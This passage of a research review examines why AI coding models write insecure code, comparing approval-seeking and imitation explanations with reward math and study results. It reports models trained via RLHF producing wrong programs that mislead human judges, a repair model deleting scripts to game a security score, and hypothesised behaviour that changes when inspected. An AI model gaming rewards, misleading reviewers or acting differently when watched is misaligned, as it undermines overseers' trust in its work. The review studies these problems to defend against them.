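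Human-written code received about as little human review as the agents' code. In projects where the researchers had pull requests from both, 29% of the agents' and 35% of the humans' received no review at all. A human took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans'. The comments differed in content. About a quarter of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with fewer than 2% on human work. Most of the rest count as human review, but that category includes comments such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me").

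Other counts also show that agents' code gets roughly as much human review as people's code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, averaged across projects, 34.5% of agents' merged pull requests and 30.5% of humans' had no human review. But the only person to review an agent's code is often the one who ran the agent. The paper warns that defensible choices of method lead to opposite conclusions, either that agents' code gets ordinary review or that nobody independent has read most of it.

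The share of pull requests with review records also varies by agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports such records for 5.4% of pull requests by OpenAI's Codex agent and 51.2% of those by Copilot, which is more closely integrated into GitHub. Some evidence suggests that developers review AI-written code more closely than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were stricter or that there were more mistakes to fix.

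A developer may read an agent's code before opening the pull request, so someone may have checked the code even when no review is recorded. These counts also don't measure whether reviewers looked for security flaws.

### Approval as a signal of security

A developer's acceptance or high rating of a program says little about its security. Suppose that a user marks a program down by an amount $L$ on noticing a flaw, and notices it with detection probability $d$. On average the flaw then costs the program

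$$d \times L.$$

If two users in 14 notice the flaw, as happened among the engineers using Gemini, the average penalty is a seventh of what an informed user would impose. The insecure version would still get the better average rating if it had a visible advantage, such as shorter code or a quicker answer, that raised its ratings by more than this. Without such an advantage, even a small penalty could teach a model to avoid the flaw, given enough ratings.

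So users' approval is a poor signal of security, but that doesn't show that models exploit this. Users are also overconfident where no model could be exploiting it. The Java developers were just as sure of the code they had written without AI, and Ryu and colleagues' participants accepted flaws that the researchers had planted. The Codex model in Perry and colleagues' experiment probably didn't exploit overconfidence either, because they describe training on people's comparisons of answers as a step added for later assistants such as ChatGPT. A model that had only learned to continue code could leave its users overconfident if its code ran and they did not know what to check.

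The model would be exploiting the judge's blind spot only if its behaviour depended on that blind spot. For example, flaws would have to become more common after training that rewards approval, or when the context suggests a less careful reader. User studies cannot show either pattern, because they vary the help people receive but not the model's training or its information about the reader.

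## The view that models aim at what a judge can see

The argument that models seek approval starts with the scores used in post-training. If no test, rating or judging model detects a missing security check, the score gives a model no reason to include one. If the check also makes the program longer or more likely to fail a test, training discourages it. This can happen unintentionally, just as Composer learned to send invalid commands without anyone at Cursor intending it.

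Progress in Veracode's tests fits this account. Until late 2026, the models tested became far better at writing code that compiles but hardly better at making it secure. Developers are also overconfident about code that runs, so their ratings are unlikely to correct for flaws that tests miss. On this view, hidden flaws persist because judges don't reliably notice them. If judges did, the flaws would have reduced the model's reward, and training would have made them rare. The argument is attractive because one mechanism explains both why working code became common and why secure code did not.

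### True quality, human ratings and training reward

"Approval" can mean several things, and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are easy to confuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is then trained to raise the predicted rating.

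- True quality, $R^*$, is what the developer actually wants, such as a program that works on every input and resists attack. Measuring it usually takes experts with plenty of time.
- The human rating, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the verdict of one person with limited time.
- The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is an automatic score that stands in for the rating, because people cannot rate every attempt a model makes in training.

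The joined version of `find_user` has low true quality, but a developer who runs it and gets Alice's record would rate it highly. A reward model trained on many such ratings would also score it highly.

A model can also raise its training reward in a way that people notice. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising model that improved its automatic score by writing barely readable summaries. Hidden flaws are more troublesome because both the reward and the person can miss them. When the reward comes from unit tests, as in much of the training of coding models, the tests act as the judge and no human rates the code.

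The gap between true quality and human ratings is wide for security. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked 18 developers to compare pairs of programs, with three developers for each pair. In 207 pairs, one program had a vulnerability found by a static analyser, and the other was a repaired version. The developers called the two equally secure in 73.9% of these pairs. The published accuracy of 59.7% counts each tie as half right, so they must have picked the secure program in about 23% of pairs and the vulnerable one in about 3%. None of them reported low confidence. Their accuracy was 84.9% on correctness, which they could check by running the programs.

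Language models did much better on the security pairs. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, scored 99%. But Liu and colleagues had told the models in the prompt to compare security. They also trained smaller models to compare code. When they left the criterion out of the prompt, accuracy on security fell from 95% to 83% for one of these models and from 92% to 74% for another. A judging model that could recognise a flaw may therefore overlook it when asked only which program is better.

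### When a safeguard pays

As with users' ratings, a flaw costs a program $dL$ on average, where $d$ is the detection probability and $L$ the loss if the judge notices. A safeguard would remove the flaw but costs $c$, measured in the same units of reward. The cost might come from a penalty on length, or from the risk that the extra code breaks a functional test. The safeguard therefore pays only if

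$$dL > c.$$

Here is the rule with invented numbers. Being caught costs the whole reward ($L = 1$) and each safeguard costs 0.05.

| Problem | Detection probability | Expected penalty | Cost of the safeguard | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program crashes on an empty name | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | yes |
| Any visitor can open any user's record | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | no |

Training would quickly remove the crash, but it would also discourage the permission check. A judge could make the check worth including by noticing more than 5% of such flaws or by penalizing the few it notices more heavily. With $L = 10$, for example, the expected penalty for leaving the records open would be 0.20, which is enough to make the check worth including.

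By the same rule, approval-seeking is a poor explanation for a flaw when the defence has almost no drawback. For a parameterised query, $c$ is close to zero, so even a 2% chance of detection should favour it over a query built by joining strings. Approval-seeking explains flaws better when the defence takes real work or might reject legitimate input, as with permission checks, file path limits and text cleaning.

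Real judges also raise false alarms, which weaken the incentive further. If a judge flags insecure code with probability $s$ and secure code with probability $f$, adding the safeguard lowers the expected penalty only by $(s-f)L$, and the condition becomes

$$(s-f)\,L > c.$$

Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, measured these probabilities for several automatic judges on code written by three OpenAI models. Their own system, FALCON, has one model write attack scripts, runs them against the program and checks a record of what happened.

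| Judge | Flags insecure cases ($s$) | Flags secure cases ($f$) | $s-f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, a static analyser | 34% | 18% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 reading the code | 72% | 50% | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash reading the code | 73% | 37% | 0.36 |
| FALCON's check, with GPT-5.2 | 99.8% | 2.7% | 0.97 |

GPT-5.2 flags most of the insecure cases but also half of the secure ones, so a model trained against its verdicts would gain little from writing secure code. FALCON's figure overstates its ability, because in this comparison the benchmark supplied the attacks and FALCON only had to recognise whether they succeeded.

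A reward can include a security score without pushing a model towards secure code. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a reward that gives a weight of 0.6 to functional tests and 0.4 to Bandit, a static analyser. In the pilot evaluation, Bandit flagged nothing in any model's code, so every program got full marks for security and that part of the score could not favour one program over another.

### Predicting the judge, or a habit from training

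The rule doesn't specify where effort is weighed against penalties. In one version of approval-seeking, which could be called *judge prediction*, the model estimates in each case what its judge will notice. It might write a careful permission check for a security engineer but leave it out for a beginner. In the other version, *trained neglect*, the weighing happened only during training. The reward covered security too weakly to justify the effort, or not at all, so the model learned a fixed habit of omitting safeguards and would write the same code for both users.

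Judge prediction would be a more serious problem than trained neglect. If a model wrote safer code whenever it expected an inspection, inspections would make the rest of its code look safer than it was. With trained neglect, an audit of a random sample would represent the rest accurately. Experiments that vary the requester or the expected reviewer test judge prediction directly, because only judge prediction makes the code depend on who the model expects to read it.

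If training teaches a model to neglect security, flaws should instead become more common as the model trains on a reward that ignores it. If they only stay as common as they were after pretraining, imitation explains where they came from, and the reward just failed to remove them.

The available evidence fits this weaker role better. Copilot's Codex model learned mainly by continuing existing code and still often wrote vulnerable code, so models could acquire the flaws without approval training. Veracode's security pass rate then stayed flat for years instead of falling, although the models' growing skill could have hidden a push towards neglecting security. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) warns that a model trained to pass tests may still write vulnerable code, but its experiments used ordinary programming benchmarks and did not measure whether such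 training makes vulnerabilities more common.

### Wrong programs that look right

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on whether training for approval produces code that misleads its judges. They used APPS, a collection of algorithm problems with about 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct if it passed every test for its problem. They started with DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model, and first trained it to imitate correct solutions.

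Wen and colleagues did not have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. In a pilot study, the people judging programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. The researchers therefore gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, and 0 to all others. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63). Correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

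Ten students then judged programs from before and after the reinforcement learning without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it on their own tests and earned more for correct verdicts. The students' approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for programs written after the training, but correctness hardly improved. The share of wrong verdicts rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and the share of incorrect programs that the students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

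The students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so carelessness does not explain the errors. Incorrect programs from the original model typically failed the first test a student wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all of the student's tests. The trained model's incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which made mistakes harder to find by reading. Nine of the ten students made more errors on the trained model's programs, but with such a small group the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

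In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found major bugs in the code behind the earlier paper. They corrected and reran one experiment, which tested question answering rather than programming. A model had to answer a question about a long story and argue for its answer. A general reward model, trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers, then scored the result.

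The training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model did not have the story, so it could not check the answers. On most examples, then, the model could learn little except how to sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both models, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and made some smaller changes. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved accuracy in the original experiment. They also tried the newer model with the stories cut short again. It learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. In their summary, they blame the original result entirely on the missing text, but this last test suggests that the choice of model or the smaller changes mattered too. They did not repeat the part of the study where people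 judged the answers.

Chandna and colleagues checked the setup of the programming task but did not rerun the training. The setup cut off the end of roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have rewarded dense code that people find hard to read. Even so, they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

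A control run by Wen and colleagues is another reason to think the limits do not fully explain the result. They trained a model in the same way but rewarded it only when it passed all the tests. Correctness rose, and the students' acceptance of incorrect programs increased much less than under the two-test reward. If the control run had the same limits on length, which seems likely, the incomplete reward caused most of the harm. The programming result is weaker than it first appeared, and nobody has replicated it, but it still gives the view some support.

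Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people would write, which would be a form of judge prediction. Trained neglect explains the result equally well, because a model that has learned to handle simple inputs and ignore rare ones will pass simple tests no matter who writes them. The model received no information about the students, so the experiment could not show whether it would have adapted to a different judge.

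The original study and the critique are both about correctness, not security. The APPS problems have no attacker, and nobody counted vulnerabilities in the answers. The result is still relevant because a bug that appears only on rare inputs is like a hidden security flaw: a hurried judge will probably not test for it. But applying the result to security is an inference. The two-test reward was also weaker than the rewards companies describe for their coding models, which usually use many more tests.

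### When security counts towards the reward

Le and colleagues ran the closest experiment on security itself. They trained two small Qwen models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a reward that was half functional tests and half security score. Only the source of the security score varied. They then tested the models on 164 new tasks, using the benchmark's own functional and security tests, which had not been part of the reward.

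| Source of the security score | Working and secure, 3B model | Working and secure, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Model trained to score security | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Average of the two | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON's attacks | 49.3% | 68.7% |

Every model's reward rose during training. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the rewards from the static analyser and the scoring model kept rising even as performance on the new tasks declined. By then, the rewards had stopped tracking what they were meant to measure. However, the test results combine function and security, so they do not show how much of the decline came from new vulnerabilities.

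In an experiment from the same paper, the score improved without any training. GPT-5.4-mini wrote programs and revised them for up to five rounds in response to a judge. When the judge was a language model reading the code, the share of programs it judged secure rose by 16 points, but the share that were actually working and secure did not rise. A judge that makes many random errors will eventually pass a bad program if it gets enough chances, so this result need not mean that GPT-5.4-mini was trying to satisfy the judge. With FALCON as the judge, the share of programs that were actually working and secure rose from 61% to 87%.

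One crude way for a model to raise its security score is to write less code. *Lightweight Yet Secure* (2026) reports that a model trained to repair scripts sometimes deleted most or all of a script, which left few or no problems to find. The model did this when the reward lacked certain checks, and the final version of the reward suppressed the behavior.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, designed their training method, SecCoderX, with this problem in mind. They trained a model to detect vulnerabilities using existing collections of flawed and repaired code. Then they trained three small coding models on 24,000 requests written to invite particular flaws. A program received 2 points if the detector judged it secure. It received another point if its length was between 30% below and 50% above that of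 the model's original answer, and lost points if it was much shorter or longer. Secure programs also received a reward for keeping the structure of the original.

The detector caught 81% of vulnerable programs in tests, but about four in ten of its alarms were false. Even so, the share of secure programs rose by 5 to 8 percentage points across the three models, for example from 47.6% to 54.0% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Functional scores changed by no more than about 2 points. An imperfect judge of security can therefore help, at least when the rest of the reward keeps the model from passing the security check with code that doesn't work.

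In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent based on Qwen 3.5 35B to change whole repositories and build web applications. They first compared it with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks both had solved. The weaker agent was less than half as likely to plan and test for the relevant security risk, and tended to stop once the functional tests passed. A model would behave this way if its training had rewarded only those tests.

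Their training began with examples of secure coding, of identifying risks in a request and of writing security tests. The agent then went through reinforcement learning with this scale of rewards:

| Result of an attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| No code change submitted | −1 |
| The change cannot be applied to the project | −0.75 |
| It fails the functional tests | −0.5 |
| It works but fails the security tests | 0.5 |
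| It works and passes the security tests | 1 |

The rule for safeguards shows what this scale encourages. Suppose that adding a safeguard breaks the functional tests with probability $q$ and otherwise gives a program that passes everything. Its average reward is then $(1-q) - 0.5q = 1 - 1.5q$. A working program without the safeguard earns $1 - 0.5d$ on average, where $d$ is the chance that the security tests catch the flaw. The safeguard pays if

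$$0.5\,d > 1.5\,q, \quad \text{or} \quad q < d/3.$$

If the tests always catch the flaw, the agent gains from adding a safeguard as long as its chance of breaking the program is below one in three. If they catch it 30% of the time, that chance must be below 10%. A purely functional reward has no security tests, so $d$ is zero and the reward discourages every safeguard that might break the program.

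Wang and colleagues also tried a second method, in which the agent learned from a copy of itself that had received detailed hints about the flaw. The fairest test of both methods uses new tasks with types of flaw absent from the training data. The last column of the table below shows the share of working programs that were also secure, calculated from the other two columns.

| Benchmark and agent | Working | Working and secure | Secure among working |
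|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, before training | 20.5% | 7.7% | 38% |
| SusVibes, after training on examples | 30.8% | 12.8% | 42% |
| SusVibes, then reinforcement learning | 33.3% | 15.4% | 46% |
| SusVibes, hints instead | 38.5% | 19.2% | 50% |
| BaxBench, before training | 31.4% | 10.7% | 34% |
| BaxBench, after training on examples | 33.6% | 13.6% | 40% |
| BaxBench, then reinforcement learning | 39.3% | 17.9% | 45% |
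| BaxBench, hints instead | 40.0% | 13.6% | 34% |

Reinforcement learning with a security reward made working programs more likely to be secure on both benchmarks, even for unfamiliar flaws. The changes involve few programs, since the SusVibes rows cover only 78 tasks. Much of the overall gain came from the model writing more programs that worked. At the end of training, half or more of the working programs were still insecure.

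### Why the improvement fits several explanations

Models' code became more secure when the judge started to notice flaws, as approval-seeking predicts, but the other explanations predict this too. Wang and colleagues' examples of secure code gave the agent better patterns to imitate, and their training may have taught it skills it lacked. A security reward also works like a standing instruction, because it adds a requirement that ordinary requests leave out.

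Wu and colleagues conclude that their models already knew how to write secure code and that the reward only brought this knowledge out. If they are right, lack of ability would be a poor explanation for the flaws the training removed. The results do not establish that the models already had this knowledge, because a model can also learn new things by practising on 24,000 requests.

One result in *SecureVibe* points towards a lack of ability. *SecureVibe* gave the model hints at four levels of detail. Naming the types of flaw to avoid barely improved security, but describing concrete attacks and how a secure program should behave helped much more. A model that left out safeguards only because nobody would notice should have been able to add them once it was told which types of flaw to avoid. This model seemed to have difficulty working out how the general type of flaw applied to the program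 it was writing.

The evidence also supports one version of approval-seeking, trained neglect, more than the other, judge prediction. Reinforcement learning changed what the models wrote on tasks they had never seen, as we would expect from trained neglect if the neglect can be trained away. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues varied what the model knew about its judge, so the improvements they found are not evidence for judge prediction.

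To show that approval training causes hidden flaws, researchers would have to train a model on a reward that ignores security and count its flaws before and after. Wu and colleagues came close to this by removing the vulnerability term from their reward. The share of secure programs barely changed, from 47.6% before training to about 48.1% after. But the rest of the reward favoured programs about as long as the model's earlier answers, so a large change in either direction was unlikely. A reward for passing functional tests would make a stronger experiment, because it would discourage safeguards that risk breaking the program.

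## The view that models reproduce the code they have seen

A model may learn to write hidden flaws before anyone rates its code. Pretraining teaches it to continue text in the most likely way, so if programmers usually build a certain query by joining strings, the model will tend to do the same. It could pick up a flaw as a lasting habit from its training data, or as a pattern to continue from its context (the text it is given while it works). The evidence about context is stronger, because researchers can change a prompt much more easily than they can retrain a model.

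### Bugs in the prompt

In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested how context affects Codex, using ordinary bugs instead of security flaws. For each of 30 short Python problems, they wrote a solution that ran but contained a subtle mistake, such as a loop that stops one step early. They then gave Codex a problem to solve, with a prompt that began with three correct solutions to other problems, three buggy ones, or none.

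Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Prompting the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little.

Chen and colleagues called this misalignment because Codex was evidently able to write better code, as it had after correct examples. Their definition also requires that the model can detect when the user wants correct code. They assumed that a little extra training would easily teach Codex to detect the instruction, but they did not do that training.

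The researchers also considered whether the buggy examples had confused the model, leaving it temporarily unable to write good code. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub is full of code with such mistakes and the examples would have looked familiar. The effect of model size also suggests that confusion mattered little, since a larger model should be harder to confuse but better at recognizing careless code and continuing in the same manner.

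Bugs inside the unfinished function hurt performance more, but the resulting failures are weaker evidence of imitation. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), the share of problems that four small models solved fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3% when the code they had to continue contained a potential bug. The models did better when they started from scratch. These failures could reflect a lack of skill, because the models had to work around an existing mistake to succeed. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the mistakes were in other functions, so Codex could have ignored them.

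### The same task with different neighbours

Chen and colleagues predicted that models would also continue insecure code with insecure code. In 2026 Sun and colleagues published the most thorough test of this prediction, using agents that could explore a project and run commands. They kept each task fixed and changed only the security of related code elsewhere in the project.

One part of the study used 96 tasks, covering 24 web applications in four programming frameworks each. The agent had to write the server side of a new application in a project that already contained up to five finished ones. The new application did not depend on the existing applications, and the request did not mention them. Each existing application had a secure and an insecure version, and both worked. The agent succeeded only if its application passed all the functional tests and resisted all the prepared attacks.

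Compared with a project that had no neighbours, insecure neighbours lowered the success rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points across three agents, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points. The 7.8-point gap between the two is the best measure of copying, because both versions gave the agent a working example, which might in itself help it get its program to run.

The other part used 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. In each task, the researchers removed code from a place that had once had a memory vulnerability and asked the agent to rewrite it. The two tasks in a pair differed in whether similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safeguard. Both had the same description, which did not mention the vulnerability. To check the agent's code, the researchers built the project and ran it on an input known to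 trigger the flaw.

All five agents succeeded much less often when the similar code was insecure. The gap averaged 35.4 percentage points and ranged from 25 to 49. It was largest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which succeeded in 91% of attempts when the surrounding code was secure and 42% when it was insecure.

One pair of transcripts shows how this happens. In OpenSC, a smart card project, GPT-5.6 Sol had to extend a file path by two bytes. Code for another type of card already did this. In the secure version, that code first checked the path's length and stopped with an error if there wasn't enough room. The agent said it would apply the block "verbatim" and copied it, including the check. In the insecure version, the other card's code had no such check. The agent again followed it, and the program crashed on the attack input.

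The 35.4-point gap applies to cases where a close template exists. Sun and colleagues kept only tasks with similar code elsewhere in the project, and agents could not complete them without reading the surrounding code. Both choices make copying more likely than in the web tasks. The C and C++ tasks also had no version without related code, so the gap combines the harm from insecure examples with the help from secure ones. Still, the comparison within each pair is sound, and it is hard to see what besides the related code could have caused such a large difference.

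### Copying a pattern or matching a standard

An agent in an insecure project might copy a particular flaw or become careless in general. Sun and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by using neighbours whose types of flaw could not occur in the new application. These neighbours made little consistent difference, whether secure or insecure.

They also made the neighbours insecure in just one CWE class at a time. The agents then wrote more flaws of that class, especially weak password protection, access to files outside the permitted directory, and cross-site scripting. The number of flaws in other classes changed little. The agents were copying specific patterns, and the effect was stronger when more neighbours had the relevant pattern.

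The Codex result looks different because its buggy examples solved unrelated problems, so the model often had no faulty line to reuse. The model seems to have matched the general quality of the code it was continuing. Later post-training may have removed much of that tendency without stopping agents from reusing convenient blocks of code. This is only a guess, because the two studies also differ in their models, tasks and types of mistake.

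### What instructions and reminders change

Sun and colleagues added one of three sentences to some requests: an instruction to follow the project's structure and code style, an instruction to be careful with existing code and not bring in bugs from it, or a general security reminder. The table shows the gap between success rates in secure and insecure C and C++ projects across the five agents.

| Added to the request | Gap between secure and insecure projects |
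|---|---|
| Nothing | 25–49 points |
| Follow the existing style | 39–55 points |
| The warning or the security reminder | 11–32 points |

Asking models to match the existing style also increased the effect of neighbouring code in the web tasks. For GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, the harm from insecure neighbouring code rose from 4.5 to 9 points. Secure neighbouring code also helped more.

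The warning reduced both the harm from insecure neighbours and the benefit from secure ones, compared with the request to follow the style. The agents seem to have relied less on the existing code altogether, when it would have been useful to copy its safeguards and leave out its flaws. Compared with no added sentence, the warning brought Claude Opus 5 with insecure neighbours back to the level it reached without neighbours, but it did not help GPT-5.6 Sol.

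The security reminder made code more secure in both secure and insecure projects, and also when there was no neighbouring code, but it did not cancel the influence of insecure examples. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the flaw in every attempt in the secure C and C++ projects, but in only 68% of attempts in the insecure ones.

### Habits from the training data

Agents also wrote vulnerable applications when they had no surrounding code to copy, so copying it cannot be the only source of flaws. Training data is an obvious candidate. Pearce and colleagues were certain that Copilot had learned from exploitable code, because it had processed so much unvetted code. But a model that has seen insecure code has usually seen secure code too, and it is harder to show that the insecure examples caused a particular flaw.

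*Broken by Default* (2026) attributes one flaw in AI-written C code to the public code that models learn from. C programs that reserve memory often multiply two numbers to work out how much they need. If the product is too large for its variable, it wraps round to a small number, and the program reserves too little. The models consistently left out the check for this, even when the prompt asked for it. The paper's explanation is that public C code overwhelmingly lacks the check. That would fit the results, but public code and model code could also both lack the check for another reason, such as its being easy to forget.

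A direct test would be to train the same model on different data. Xia and Alalfi (2025) attempted this on a small scale in *Taught by the Flawed*. They took 113,811 Python functions with descriptions and made a filtered set by removing the 6% in which the static analyser Bandit found a problem. They trained one copy of CodeT5, a small model, on all the functions and another on the filtered set.

When asked to check whether a user exists in a database, the copy trained on everything inserted the username into the query as text. The other copy used placeholders, as in the safe version of `find_user`, although its query repeated the same condition many times and needed corrections before it would run. This is what we would expect if models imitate their training code. But Xia and Alalfi reasonably call their evidence weak. They tried only five prompts, and for most of them neither copy wrote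 anything coherent enough to judge. CodeT5 had also learned from other code before the experiment began.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave seven models real Java files that stopped just before a line where a programmer had once made a mistake. On average, each model wrote about as many buggy lines (149) as correct ones (151). Of the buggy lines, 44% were identical to the programmer's original mistake, and for GPT-4o the figure was 83%.

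These models may have memorised the old files, since the collection of bugs is public and widely used. But the corrected versions are public too, so memory alone doesn't explain why a model would favour the mistake. The preceding code may mislead a model in the same way it misled the programmer. Guo and colleagues also compared the text of single lines without running them, which is a better way to study copying than correctness.

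### How human-written and model-written flaws compare

If models imitate public code, their flaws should resemble those of human programmers. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) made an early comparison in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, using 153 places in C and C++ projects where a programmer had introduced a vulnerability. They gave Copilot the file up to each of these places. It wrote the same vulnerability in 51 cases, the later repair in 39, and code that matched neither in the other 63.

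Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human programmers. The comparison was unfair to the humans because the study included only places where they had introduced security flaws. A second group of programmers would probably also have avoided some of these flaws.

The number of reproduced flaws is not clear evidence of copying either. In one example, the original programmer had forgotten to check an input, and Copilot also went on to the next step without checking it. Its code matched the vulnerable version, but a model that had never seen the file could have made the same omission.

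*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) is a much larger comparison. It covers 787,562 human-written functions from GitHub and the versions that three families of models wrote from each function's description. The scanner Semgrep searched all versions for security problems. The table gives the number of findings for some CWE classes.

| Language and type of flaw | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
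|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, SQL injection | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,200 |
| Python, command injection | 2,243 | 13,419 | 10,908 | 7,300 |
| Python, unusual conditions not checked | 13,157 | 1,539 | 528 | 8,214 |
| Java, sensitive data in log files | 3,736 | 6,915 | 30,031 | 9,271 |
| C, buffer overflow | 29,164 | 22,454 | 16,786 | 14,231 |
| C, race condition | 3,089 | 5,231 | 6,593 | 3,739 |

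(A buffer overflow writes past the end of a reserved piece of memory. In a race condition, something changes between a program's check and its use of what it checked.)

The figures for SQL injection are almost the same for humans and models, as simple imitation would predict, but most of the other figures differ. OpenAI's model had six times as many command injection findings as the human programmers, while the humans had more buffer overflows than any of the models.

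Part of the difference comes from how much code the models and humans wrote. In C, the models' functions averaged 11 lines and the human ones 26. Per thousand lines, the models' code had roughly 14 findings and the human code 8. For the most severe findings, the rates were about 2.5 and 1.8. The models' apparent advantage in C therefore comes from writing less code, and Improta and colleagues suspect that the missing lines include error handling and input checks.

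The models also worked only from a description, whereas the human programmers had a whole project. A programmer could run a command through an existing helper function, while a model working alone would have to call the operating system directly, which Semgrep is more likely to flag. This may explain some of the excess in command injection. The three model families are also dated, but the newer Claude Opus 4.8 still had security findings in about a third of 600 especially difficult tasks from the collection, mostly involving injection and concurrency.

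The findings are milder for code in actual use. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) reports 10.0 alerts per thousand lines of AI-generated code and 13.6 per thousand lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were similar, and in C the AI-generated code had more alerts per line. The types of problem differed here too, with error handling and logging problems relatively more common in AI-generated code, and problems with releasing resources and exposing information more common in human code.

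### Why imitation need not reproduce human rates

These differences count against the idea that a model draws at random from public code, but a model can imitate without doing so. When it generates text, a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the likeliest option. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of comparable public code uses an insecure form, that the model has learned this fraction exactly, and that the choice depends on a single token. At temperature $T$, the model then writes the insecure form with probability

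$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ this equals $p$. Chen and colleagues used $T = 0.2$ in the Codex experiment, where an insecure form found in 60% of public code would appear in 88% of the model's code, and one found in 40% would appear in only 12%. Imitation can therefore make common flaws more common and rare ones rarer. It could produce the extreme results that Pearce and colleagues saw, with one flaw in every completion of one program and another in none.

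This flexibility also makes the view harder to test. Whether a flaw is more or less common in model code than in human code, one can say that the model reproduced the form that was in the majority in its training data. To test that explanation, researchers would need to know how often public code that does the same job uses the insecure form. Improta and colleagues don't measure this, because they count flaws among all functions, including those that involve no choice between a secure and an insecure form.

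Some old insecure habits have nearly disappeared from AI-written code. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, compared 411 programs by nine open-weight models with 117 answers from Stack Overflow, a programming help site. All 41 of the models' password programs used strong hashing (turning a password into a code that is hard to reverse), but only one of the six human answers on passwords did. About one in eight of the human answers joined user input into an SQL query, while none of the models' programs did.

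The human answers were few and often old, so this is weak evidence about today's programmers, but it does show that models don't reproduce everything in the public archive. In Pearce and colleagues' 2021 tests, more than half of Copilot's completions contained injectable SQL, while the models in Veracode's October 2026 round failed 16% of its SQL tasks. The tests differ, but the old code is still online, so newer documentation, better selection of training data or post-training must have weakened its influence.

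### Common flaws and hidden flaws

If models imitate public code, flaws common in it will also be common in their code, whether or not a judge can see them. If models seek approval instead, visible flaws will become rare and hidden ones will remain. The flaws common in public code tend to be hidden, which makes the two views hard to tell apart.

Programmers usually fix the mistakes they notice before they publish. If they make a mistake in a fraction $w$ of programs and notice it with probability $d$, the fraction of published programs that contain it is

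$$w(1-d).$$

If programmers make each of two mistakes in 30% of programs, but notice and fix the first 90% of the time and the second only 2% of the time, then the first remains in 3% of published programs and the second in about 29%. A model that only imitated published code would therefore write programs that mostly run but contain hidden flaws, even if no judge had rated its work. So the frequency of hidden flaws in working code, which makes approval-seeking an attractive explanation, fits imitation equally well.

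Flaws that are common and easy to see are more informative. Rashidi's models wrote a secret key directly into the program in half of the samples where this was possible, while none of the human answers contained one. Anyone who reads the program can see such a key, so a judge's inability to see the flaw is not a natural explanation for it. In one sample the key was `your-secret-key`, with a comment recommending a safer arrangement for real use. Tutorials often contain placeholders like this, so imitation is a natural explanation.

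Rashidi instead attributes the keys to a tendency to write complete programs, in which every value has to be filled in. Most of the human answers were fragments that left such settings to the reader. Approval-seeking remains possible, since a judge might prefer a program that runs at once, but the model would be gaining approval for completeness rather than exploiting a flaw that nobody notices.

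### Other reasons to follow existing code

Sun and colleagues showed that insecure code in a project makes agents write more insecure code, but an agent can follow existing code for several reasons. Developers generally want new code to fit the old, and an agent may treat a project's conventions as part of the request. The effect grew when the request asked for the existing style, so agents do respond to that preference.

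Obedience explains the response to the warning less well. An agent that understood the request not to introduce bugs, and could recognise them, should have dropped the insecure patterns and kept the secure ones. In the web tasks, the agents used both less. Perhaps they could not tell the two apart while writing, although they often recognised the flaw when asked to review their code afterwards.

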